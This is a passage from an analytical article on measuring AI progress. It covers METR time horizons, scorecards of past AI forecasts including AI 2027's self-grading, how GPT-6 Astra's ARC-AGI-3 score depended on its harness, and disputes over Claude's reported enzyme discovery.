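| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The estimated 80% horizon is close to Naam's, though partly by luck, since his includes the upward adjustment. It barely moved in about seven months, which supports his claim. The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 over the same period, doubling about every five months, which is slower than METR's trend but not drastically. The agents became much better at long tasks but kept failing at some short ones, so the curve became flatter, and the 50% and 80% horizons suggest opposite conclusions about how fast real work is catching up.

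These estimates are fragile because the 80% crossings lie well below the two bands, where the true curve may have a different shape. OpenAI also warns that its employees may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they now assign harder tasks, the figures understate the progress.

METR had already published many of the reasons for such a gap, as Naam acknowledges. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has drawn the opposite lesson from the autumn's evidence. Mother Jones quotes him as saying, though not in reply to Naam, that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster. It might need only the well-specified part of research to speed up, in which case a poor record on messy work would delay it less than Naam thinks. Naam anticipates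 this objection and answers that his data come from AI research itself, which is the work that would have to speed up.

### Where the difference comes from

Part of the gap comes from whose time the benchmark measures. METR explains that the people it hires have never seen the task before, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. A task that METR lists as eight hours could then take an experienced colleague 48 minutes. If OpenAI's staff estimate task lengths by their own speed, this could explain as much as a factor of ten, which would leave a gap of about three at OpenAI and four at Google.

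The agent also lacks context that an employee has, such as memory of last month's conversations and knowledge of which parts of the software break easily. Few people include this information in a request.

The way tasks are scored also helps explain the lag. METR's tasks have clear instructions, and the results are checked automatically. When METR's researchers instead judged agents' work as a whole, success rates dropped substantially. A change to a program can pass every test and still be unacceptable to colleagues, for instance because nobody could maintain it.

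Automatic scoring also affects training. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check thousands of attempts quickly. That is possible for coding and mathematics but not for choosing a research direction, where the result may take months to appear and people may still disagree about it. Models therefore improve most on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain, even if no benchmark questions have leaked into the training data.

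METR's new suite also includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to the same article, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is consistent with the staff's verdict only if a design can clear the bar without being useful. Still, the change over the year suggests that models are improving at judgement too, though nobody has enough data yet to say how fast.

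The last cause is the time lost when an agent fails. Suppose a job takes a person an hour, and writing instructions for an agent takes five minutes. If the agent fails, the person does the whole job. Checking the agent's work takes five minutes where automatic tests exist and 30 minutes where someone has to read everything.

| Agent's success rate | Average time with automatic tests | Average time with manual checking |
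|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 80% | 22 minutes | 47 minutes |

An agent that fails half the time still saves 20 minutes if automatic tests check its work, but it wastes five minutes if a person has to check it. With manual checking, the agent has to succeed about 58% of the time to break even. The two jobs could have the same length and success rate, so a time horizon would not distinguish them.

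This also explains why OpenAI's researchers value agents that fail so often. In October the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and more than two-thirds ran at least four at once. When 101 research staff were asked what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, the median answer was 40% of their team. They work for the company that makes the agents, and most of them write software, which takes little effort to check.

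Success varies widely even within that company. Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a model's training and 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of tasks to build training and testing environments and 25% of tasks to write the code that runs finished models. METR expects much wider differences across the whole economy, with horizons that vary by several factors of ten between kinds of work.

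## Have the expert forecasts been too fast or too slow?

Some forecasts based on test scores and trends have now reached their deadlines. Forecasters mostly expected AI to do worse on tests than it did, while several company leaders expected it to change working life faster than it has. The record is short because few forecasts with a clear deadline are more than two years old. Nobody can yet judge the predicted dates for general intelligence.

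### What one missed date shows

To score a forecast fairly, people have to agree beforehand on the event, the deadline and the source that will decide the result. Even then, a question can become impossible to score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 volunteers' forecasts for 2025. Some questions were about the risk levels, from low to critical, that OpenAI assigns to its models in four areas. OpenAI dropped one of the areas, persuasion, in April 2025, so the persuasion question never got an answer.

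The level went up in the other three areas. The median forecaster had given this a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Under squared-error scoring, the kind used for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the penalties are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time, even though the median forecaster leaned the right way in two of the three areas.

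Three results are too few to call anyone a bad forecaster, and a single result is weak evidence. Suppose Ann gives each of ten events a 20% chance and Bob gives each a 60% chance. If the first event doesn't happen, the result favours Ann by only two to one, because she gave that outcome an 80% chance and Bob gave it 40%. If two of the ten events eventually happen, the odds in her favour are about 28 to one, assuming the events are independent. If all ten depend on whether one training method keeps working, they are closer to a single event, and the odds should be much nearer to two to one.

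A forecast date usually implies a probability. A forecaster whose median is 2028 thinks there is about a 50% chance that the event will come later, so it would not be very surprising if it hadn't happened by the end of 2028. It is much more surprising when an event happens that a forecaster gave a 5% chance.

### Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of progress. Todd, a writer on AI, had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he later joined LEAP as a forecaster.

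| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems with checkable answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competition programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026; the average was well below that | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
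| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |

Todd says superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but were still too slow. He says only the company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and he thinks their forecasts would have been right if whatever they predicted within six months had been expected in six to 18 months instead. Three of his own formal forecasts fell within the range he had given, and the other two were too slow.

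He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. If the odds of a correct answer double at each step, five steps take a model from 2% to about 40%, although the first step adds only two points. Forecasters who add a fixed number of points each year will underestimate how fast scores rise in the middle of the range.

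The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, also found that its experts had forecast too little progress. On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, the median expert forecast a best score of 14%, and models reached 33%. (Todd's figure of 53% probably comes from a different part of the test or a later check.) Before the panel's spring survey closed, a new METR measurement showed that the 80% time horizon had already grown about five-sixths as much, counted in doublings, as the median expert expected by the end of 2026.

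### Testing the scorecard

Three of the five measures in the table are scores on tasks that a computer can mark, and models improve fastest on such tasks. Gains on all three came from the same few models, so they are not independent evidence that forecasters are too slow. The other two measures concern the use of AI, and one of those is doubtful. LEAP's panellists started from a figure of 2%, which economists later revised to about 4%. If the 5.7% comes from the revised series, use grew by a factor of about 1.4, while a forecaster who predicted a rise from 2% to 4% expected it to double. In that case the forecasters overestimated growth, and their forecasts were too low only because their starting point was.

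Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

The survey Epoch AI analysed is a better test of the claim that nearly everyone's forecasts were too slow, because it covers a fixed list of questions with the same deadline.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
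| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, ordinary computer work | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

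These forecasters were close on tests. They were almost exactly right twice, too slow twice and too fast once. The FrontierMath forecast looks better than it was, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. The respondents weren't typical forecasters. Most came through the social network X or a newsletter, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. That suggests people who already expected fast progress forecast the tests well, and that Todd's "almost everyone" describes the rest. But within the survey, those who expected HLMI by 2030 scored no better than those who expected it later.

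The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, the only one that was too fast, may have missed because of flaws in the test. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, because it estimated the error rate at 5% to 10%. But OpenAI's later audit implied that about 16% of the problems reject correct fixes. If so, no model could have reached the forecast 88% without having seen the answers.

The revenue forecasts missed partly because they started from an old figure. The organisers had used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024, but by December the three companies' combined revenue was nearer $6.4 billion. Even someone who tripled the correct figure would have forecast about $19 billion.

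### The milestones of 2023, and a mathematical surprise

AI Impacts' survey of October 2023 contains older forecasts for particular tasks. Grace and colleagues asked when each of 39 tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. The combined answers gave several tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and independently fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further for a particular purpose). All but six tasks had at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

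Nobody has formally judged whether these milestones have been met, which is hard because the definition concerns what a laboratory could do, not what it has done. But the best models can now finish some software tasks that take a person a working week, so both milestones look feasible about two years before the even-odds date. This is only mild evidence that the forecasts were too slow, because someone who gives an event even odds by 2028 already thinks it has a fair chance of happening by 2026.

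Mathematics is a clearer miss. According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey thought that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. Each respondent to the 2023 survey answered questions about only four tasks, which left about 250 estimates per task. If the organisers did the same in 2024, the 2054 date represents at most a few hundred of the respondents. It is also hard to reconcile with the same survey's date of 2042 for HLMI. Respondents seem to have thought that machines would do every human task better than people about twelve years before they could solve a famous open problem, unless they didn't count a problem that no human had solved as a human task.

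In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians have not yet validated the solution, and doing so could take years. In November the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Such a proof leaves much less room for error, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Because a human took part, the proof might still not qualify under a strict question about AI working alone.

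Todd had given a 7% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by December 2027. LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2040. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected such results soon. When he said so in July 2025, the critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### Dates that company leaders gave

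Company leaders have made fewer scorable forecasts, usually in speeches and blog posts. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. He did not say whose code. The most favourable reading is that he meant Anthropic's own code. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's statement that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into its software as of November 2026.

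The latest date in Amodei's forecast was September 2025, so even Anthropic may have reached 90% as much as 14 months late. Todd's correction, which turns six months into at most 18, allows a delay of 12 months. It could still be right, because Anthropic may have passed 90% some time before November, but it fits best at the company that uses AI most heavily. The share of code that AI writes is also a weak guide to its share of the work. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, and people still set the direction of most of it.

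In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Software companies started to use agents heavily in 2025. There is little sign of the change in output, though "materially" is vague enough that Altman could defend the claim.

In the summer of 2026, Sam Altman said that "we were all too ambitious" about timing, according to Antena 3's *Sam Altman recunoaște că a estimat greșit ritmul*, a Romanian news report. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, he had expected AI to transform many more software businesses quickly, but customers kept buying from the same firms and using the same tools. He compared them with people who kept renting films from Blockbuster after Netflix began mailing DVDs. SMARTmania's *Šéf ChatGPT*, a Czech report of the same interview, adds that he blamed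 AI companies for failing to build the right product and did not say how far OpenAI had moved its estimates. His admission carries some weight because his company would gain from rapid adoption.

It's too early to judge Anthropic's forecast about human-level systems. In March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, uses that term for AI that is, among other things, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, made the prediction testable, and estimated about a 6% chance that it would come true. Anthropic's forecast will be another that was too fast unless such systems arrive on time, in which case Redwood's will be one of the worst in this record.

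Someone with no product to sell can make the same mistake. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies today's AI, predicted in 2016 that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. By his count, American regulators have now approved about a hundred AI systems for reading scans, and the profession is still growing. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes an interview in which Hinton gives two reasons for his mistake. Cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans. He had also based his idea of the whole profession on one former student, who disliked people and did nothing but interpret images.

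### *AI 2027*, graded by its authors

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is unusual because it makes many numerical predictions that the group later graded itself. In the scenario, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by the end of that year.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team, explained at publication that Daniel Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. The scenario used 2027 because it was still his modal year, the year he thought most likely. The median can be later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail of late possibilities. If someone gives 2027 a 25% chance, 2028 a 20% chance, and spreads most of the rest over the following decades, 2027 is the most likely year, but the event probably won't have happened by then. Other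 members of the team had later medians, and the post suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that events overall were moving at about 0.65 times the pace of the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, an event that the scenario places 20 months after its publication would happen after about 31 months.

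The grades for individual predictions varied considerably. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model got 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. Progress on the 80% time horizon was 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against the trajectory the scenario's forecasting model should have produced, and 0.66 times when measured against the published graph, which contained an error. The published graph is the stricter test.

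The average also depends on how one combines the grades. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Second Thoughts, a blog that covers AI progress, objected that the 65% mostly came from things like benchmarks and data-centre construction. On the measure closest to the story's plot, how much AI speeds up AI research, Lifland and Kokotajlo's own grade was only 17%. One of them replied that revenue had by then passed the scenario's prediction, which he considered important evidence of real usefulness. Todd's figures support the revenue claim. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

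By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the estimate of the overall pace to between 0.7 and 0.9. It also listed some predictions that had clearly failed, such as a Chinese government drive to merge the country's AI projects.

### Later, then earlier

Meanwhile the authors kept changing their dates for the future. Kokotajlo's medians went like this.

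| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| About the start of 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The change in the last row is therefore bigger than it looks. In August, Kokotajlo had given the harder milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

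When the forecast dates moved later, newspapers treated the change as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says this coverage contained substantial errors. Three months after the later dates came out, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier again.

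The November revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. It based this on METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate presumably comes from raising 2 to the power of 0.8, which gives 1.74. The same calculation at the ends of METR's range for the speedup, 1.3 and 3, gives about 1.2 and 2.4. A factor of 1.7 would put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario, on a measure that had scored 17% in February.

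All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Most of the methods they tried gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on the METR report or on Anthropic's own figures.

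Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Either the model was badly wrong or the estimate is, and the forecasters concluded that it was the model. If the economists who credit the acceleration to greater spending are right, the estimate is too high and much of the case for the revision disappears. Zvi, who shares most of the project's worries, writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the revision goes in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50%, and wonders why it took a METR report to make people believe what the companies had been saying for months.

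These forecasters moved their medians by a year or more, in both directions, within twelve months. Their stated uncertainty was wider than these shifts. In August, Kokotajlo's 10th-to-90th-percentile range for the automated coder was January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's was June 2027 to 2070.

### Why both camps have a case

An earlier forecasting tournament on the website Metaculus, which offered money for accuracy, had shown a similar split. An analysis for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The commentator Hanania also separates the prediction that AI will get much better very fast, which he thinks has clearly come true, from the prediction that it will transform the world. Because AI has improved so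 fast, he finds the absence of growth and job losses more puzzling. Epoch AI quotes a similar observation by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that models become more impressive at the pace optimists predict and more useful at the pace sceptics predict.

A test score depends on the model and the people who train it. An effect on the economy also requires a product that people want, buyers who will change their habits, and a job in which the automated task was the main expense. Hinton's forecast failed because the last condition wasn't met, and Altman's because the first two weren't. People who follow test scores and people who follow national statistics can therefore each point to a run of correct forecasts.

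Revenue doesn't fit this division, since it is an economic measure and forecasters badly underestimated it. But it measures what customers pay, which can rise long before they get much more done. It is also still small relative to a national economy. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so $100 billion would be about a third of one percent of it, even if every customer were American. AI revenue could double again, and far exceed forecasts again, without much effect on growth figures.

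## How does a test result become a claim that general intelligence is near?

AI companies can point to test scores that beat most forecasts. Getting from such a score to a claim that AGI is near usually takes six steps:

1. A company chooses a test and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and number of attempts.
2. The company treats the score as a measure of a skill, such as reasoning or hacking.
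3. Readers take the skill as a sign of broad ability.
4. Someone calls the broad ability AGI.
5. Announcements and headlines leave out the conditions of the test.
6. Outsiders check the result, usually after the news has spread.

Each step from a test result to a claim about AGI adds doubt. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the test was fair, and equally sure that the score reflects the skill, that the skill reflects broad ability, and that such ability deserves the name AGI. If the doubts are independent, the reader should be only 41% sure (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) that the score supports the claim. If it doesn't, AGI could still be near, but the evidence would have to come from somewhere else.

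### Where the steps fail

A company decides which results to put first. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has about 40 results in its tables, and its opening paragraph names three scores, all between 98% and 100%. Further down, it reports 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of multi-step business workflows. A company may also have ties to the test. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and apparently told Epoch AI to keep this quiet until the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, according to Fortune (2025).

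A test score measures success on particular tasks, but a skill such as hacking covers many more. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that models had seen these vulnerabilities in training, so it built a second version from ones that were at most three months old. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder. Either way, the old test overstated how well both models could hack on fresh problems, and it understated Astra's lead, which was 21.5 points on the old test and 33.5 on the new one.

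Psychologists have found for over a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the rest, so an employer can learn something about an applicant's planning from a reasoning test. With a model, much depends on what its developers trained it to do. The firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra did worse than Sol on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. The gap was apparently about 80 points on a chess-style rating scale, which by the usual formula means Sol's work would win about 61% of direct comparisons.

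Models' abilities tend to rise together as developers spend more on training, so a record on one test is some evidence of broad ability. Artificial Analysis replaced its index the next day with one that has harder tasks, and the tie at 61 may partly reflect the old index's limits.

A loose definition of AGI makes it easier to go from a test result to a claim that AGI is near. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which a test could at least approximate. OpenAI has such a test, GDPval, but published no result for Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). Shortly before Astra's launch, Sam Altman had reportedly dismissed the term AGI as badly defined and useful for marketing at most, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, Gary Marcus called it an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate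 fiat", as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

Qualifications disappear because each writer has less space than the last. A test organiser may publish twelve results, the company prints the best one with a footnote, and a headline has no room for the footnote.

Checks by outsiders can take months. Meta disputed accusations about its Llama 4 scores in 2025, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). Early access also favours positive reactions. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complains that enthusiasts get to try new models before the launch and sceptics do not. He is a sceptic himself, but this difference in access would explain why initial enthusiasm so often fades.

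### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* how it set a human baseline. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. Because it excludes people who failed the level, the baseline is a little better than a typical player's performance. A model's score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it needs.

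ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort in each. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. These preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations, so Astra can build on its earlier reasoning.

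| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

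The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, it also unexpectedly scored higher with no effort than with low effort, so a single score from that harness may not be very stable.

OpenAI's announcement said that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. A table compared this with 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI explained that it had used its own harness for Astra, that this changed two settings to better match real use, and that the changes did not target ARC-AGI-3 in particular. The footnote omitted the 62.7% and the fact that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness.

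In the same harness, Astra got 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. It is unclear how Sol would do with its hidden reasoning preserved, and a good harness can greatly improve an older model's results. The Next Web reports that with a harness built by Nvidia, Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level. Clearing every level doesn't guarantee a score near 100%, since extra moves lower the score, but part of the gap between 99.9% and the older models' scores evidently came from the software around the models.

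ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, and admitted that it had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the foundation also wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and Mike Knoop, one of its founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and it had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove this. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people have to learn.

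Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further at the press briefing. According to an account reproduced in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no such claim in its launch materials.

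On the same day, The Next Web published *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). The headline left out Brockman's hedges, though his closing line invited that. The Next Web later admitted that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harnesses. Its follow-up article, *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, reported on the same basis that Astra had reached "human parity". That phrase came from Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, in a statement that OpenAI printed on its launch page. His statement did not mention the harness either.

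Reporters could have given both scores, because ARC Prize published them on launch day. Buntz (2026) put both in a headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, and the software developer Simon Willison reported both with their costs.

Some of the sceptical coverage was careless too. The Next Web's later headline credits the score to the harness and "not the model", but a harness can't play the games on its own, and Astra was far ahead of Sol without the adapter. Live Science describes the adapter as proprietary and closed to rival developers, while The Next Web reports that it relies on documented features open to any developer. Both may be right if anyone building on Astra can use the features but rivals can't apply them to their own models. Live Science also says Astra's price rose by 250%, but an increase from $4 to $10 is 150%.

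There are good arguments for each score. The 99.9% is a fair measure of what a system built on Astra can do with these games, because a person who plays a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and customers can use the adapter's features. The 62.7% is the right number to compare with 7.8%, because ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should manage without such help, and it can compare companies only if it uses one harness for everybody. Neither score supports going past the second step on the list, because a model that quickly learns small games with fixed rules might still be slow to learn a job.

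### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had made a discovery in biology. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude did it "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The announcement did not explicitly mention AGI, but a machine that makes discoveries on its own is close to what many people mean by the term.

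About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They examined more than 200,000 and picked 20 for closer study. One agent noticed that, in viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for one of these enzymes sits beside a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind today's gene-editing tools. Anthropic's scientists found in laboratory experiments that the row of repeats produces a series of distinct short RNAs. They named the system ART, but its function is unknown.

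The preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) concludes that language models can "initiate biological discoveries". Dario Amodei wrote on social media that he suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, and told the UN Security Council the same day that the finding was "preliminary", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Financial Express soon presented the suspicion as fact in its headline, *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, was more careful in the article than in the headline, explaining that the function was unknown and that other researchers had already identified the enzyme, so only the row of repeats and a partner protein were said to be new.

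Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group had not published its work. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian report, adds that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement. For three years he had used Claude to write code and edit drafts, including some about these enzymes. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on these drafts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on any user's conversations, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no published description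 of ART. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that no evidence has emerged that his work influenced the search.

Whether ART was new and whether Claude found it unaided are separate questions. Mestre may well have been first, and Anthropic may still be right that nobody had published it. If Claude had no help from Mestre's drafts, finding in 21 hours something that specialists had spent years on is good evidence of skill, even if he was first. If it had seen them, it may have been partly remembering. Yoon and colleagues cite transcripts in which the agent notices the repeats in the raw DNA. This suggests that Claude found ART unaided, but a transcript may not show why a model finds a sequence interesting. An outside auditor could search Claude's training data for the drafts, which would settle more than further statements from either side.

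Even an unaided find would be little evidence of broad ability. People chose the family of enzymes and did the laboratory work, while Claude searched through more data than any person could read, a task where software has an advantage. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results "very interesting" but said that they did not demonstrate gene editing.

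### When tests make a system look weaker than it is

OpenAI's table lists Astra at 98.5% and Sol at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the first test in ARC Prize's series, which is now saturated. The two models look almost equal on that test, but they are 55 points apart on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness. With the Provider Adapter, ARC-AGI-3 is now saturated too, so a model far better than Astra could score only a tenth of a point higher.

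The settings can also lower a model's score. Someone who ran Astra at low effort in the Standard harness would have reported 17.5% for a model that can reach 62.7%. The low-effort run cost $12,000 more than the one at maximum effort.

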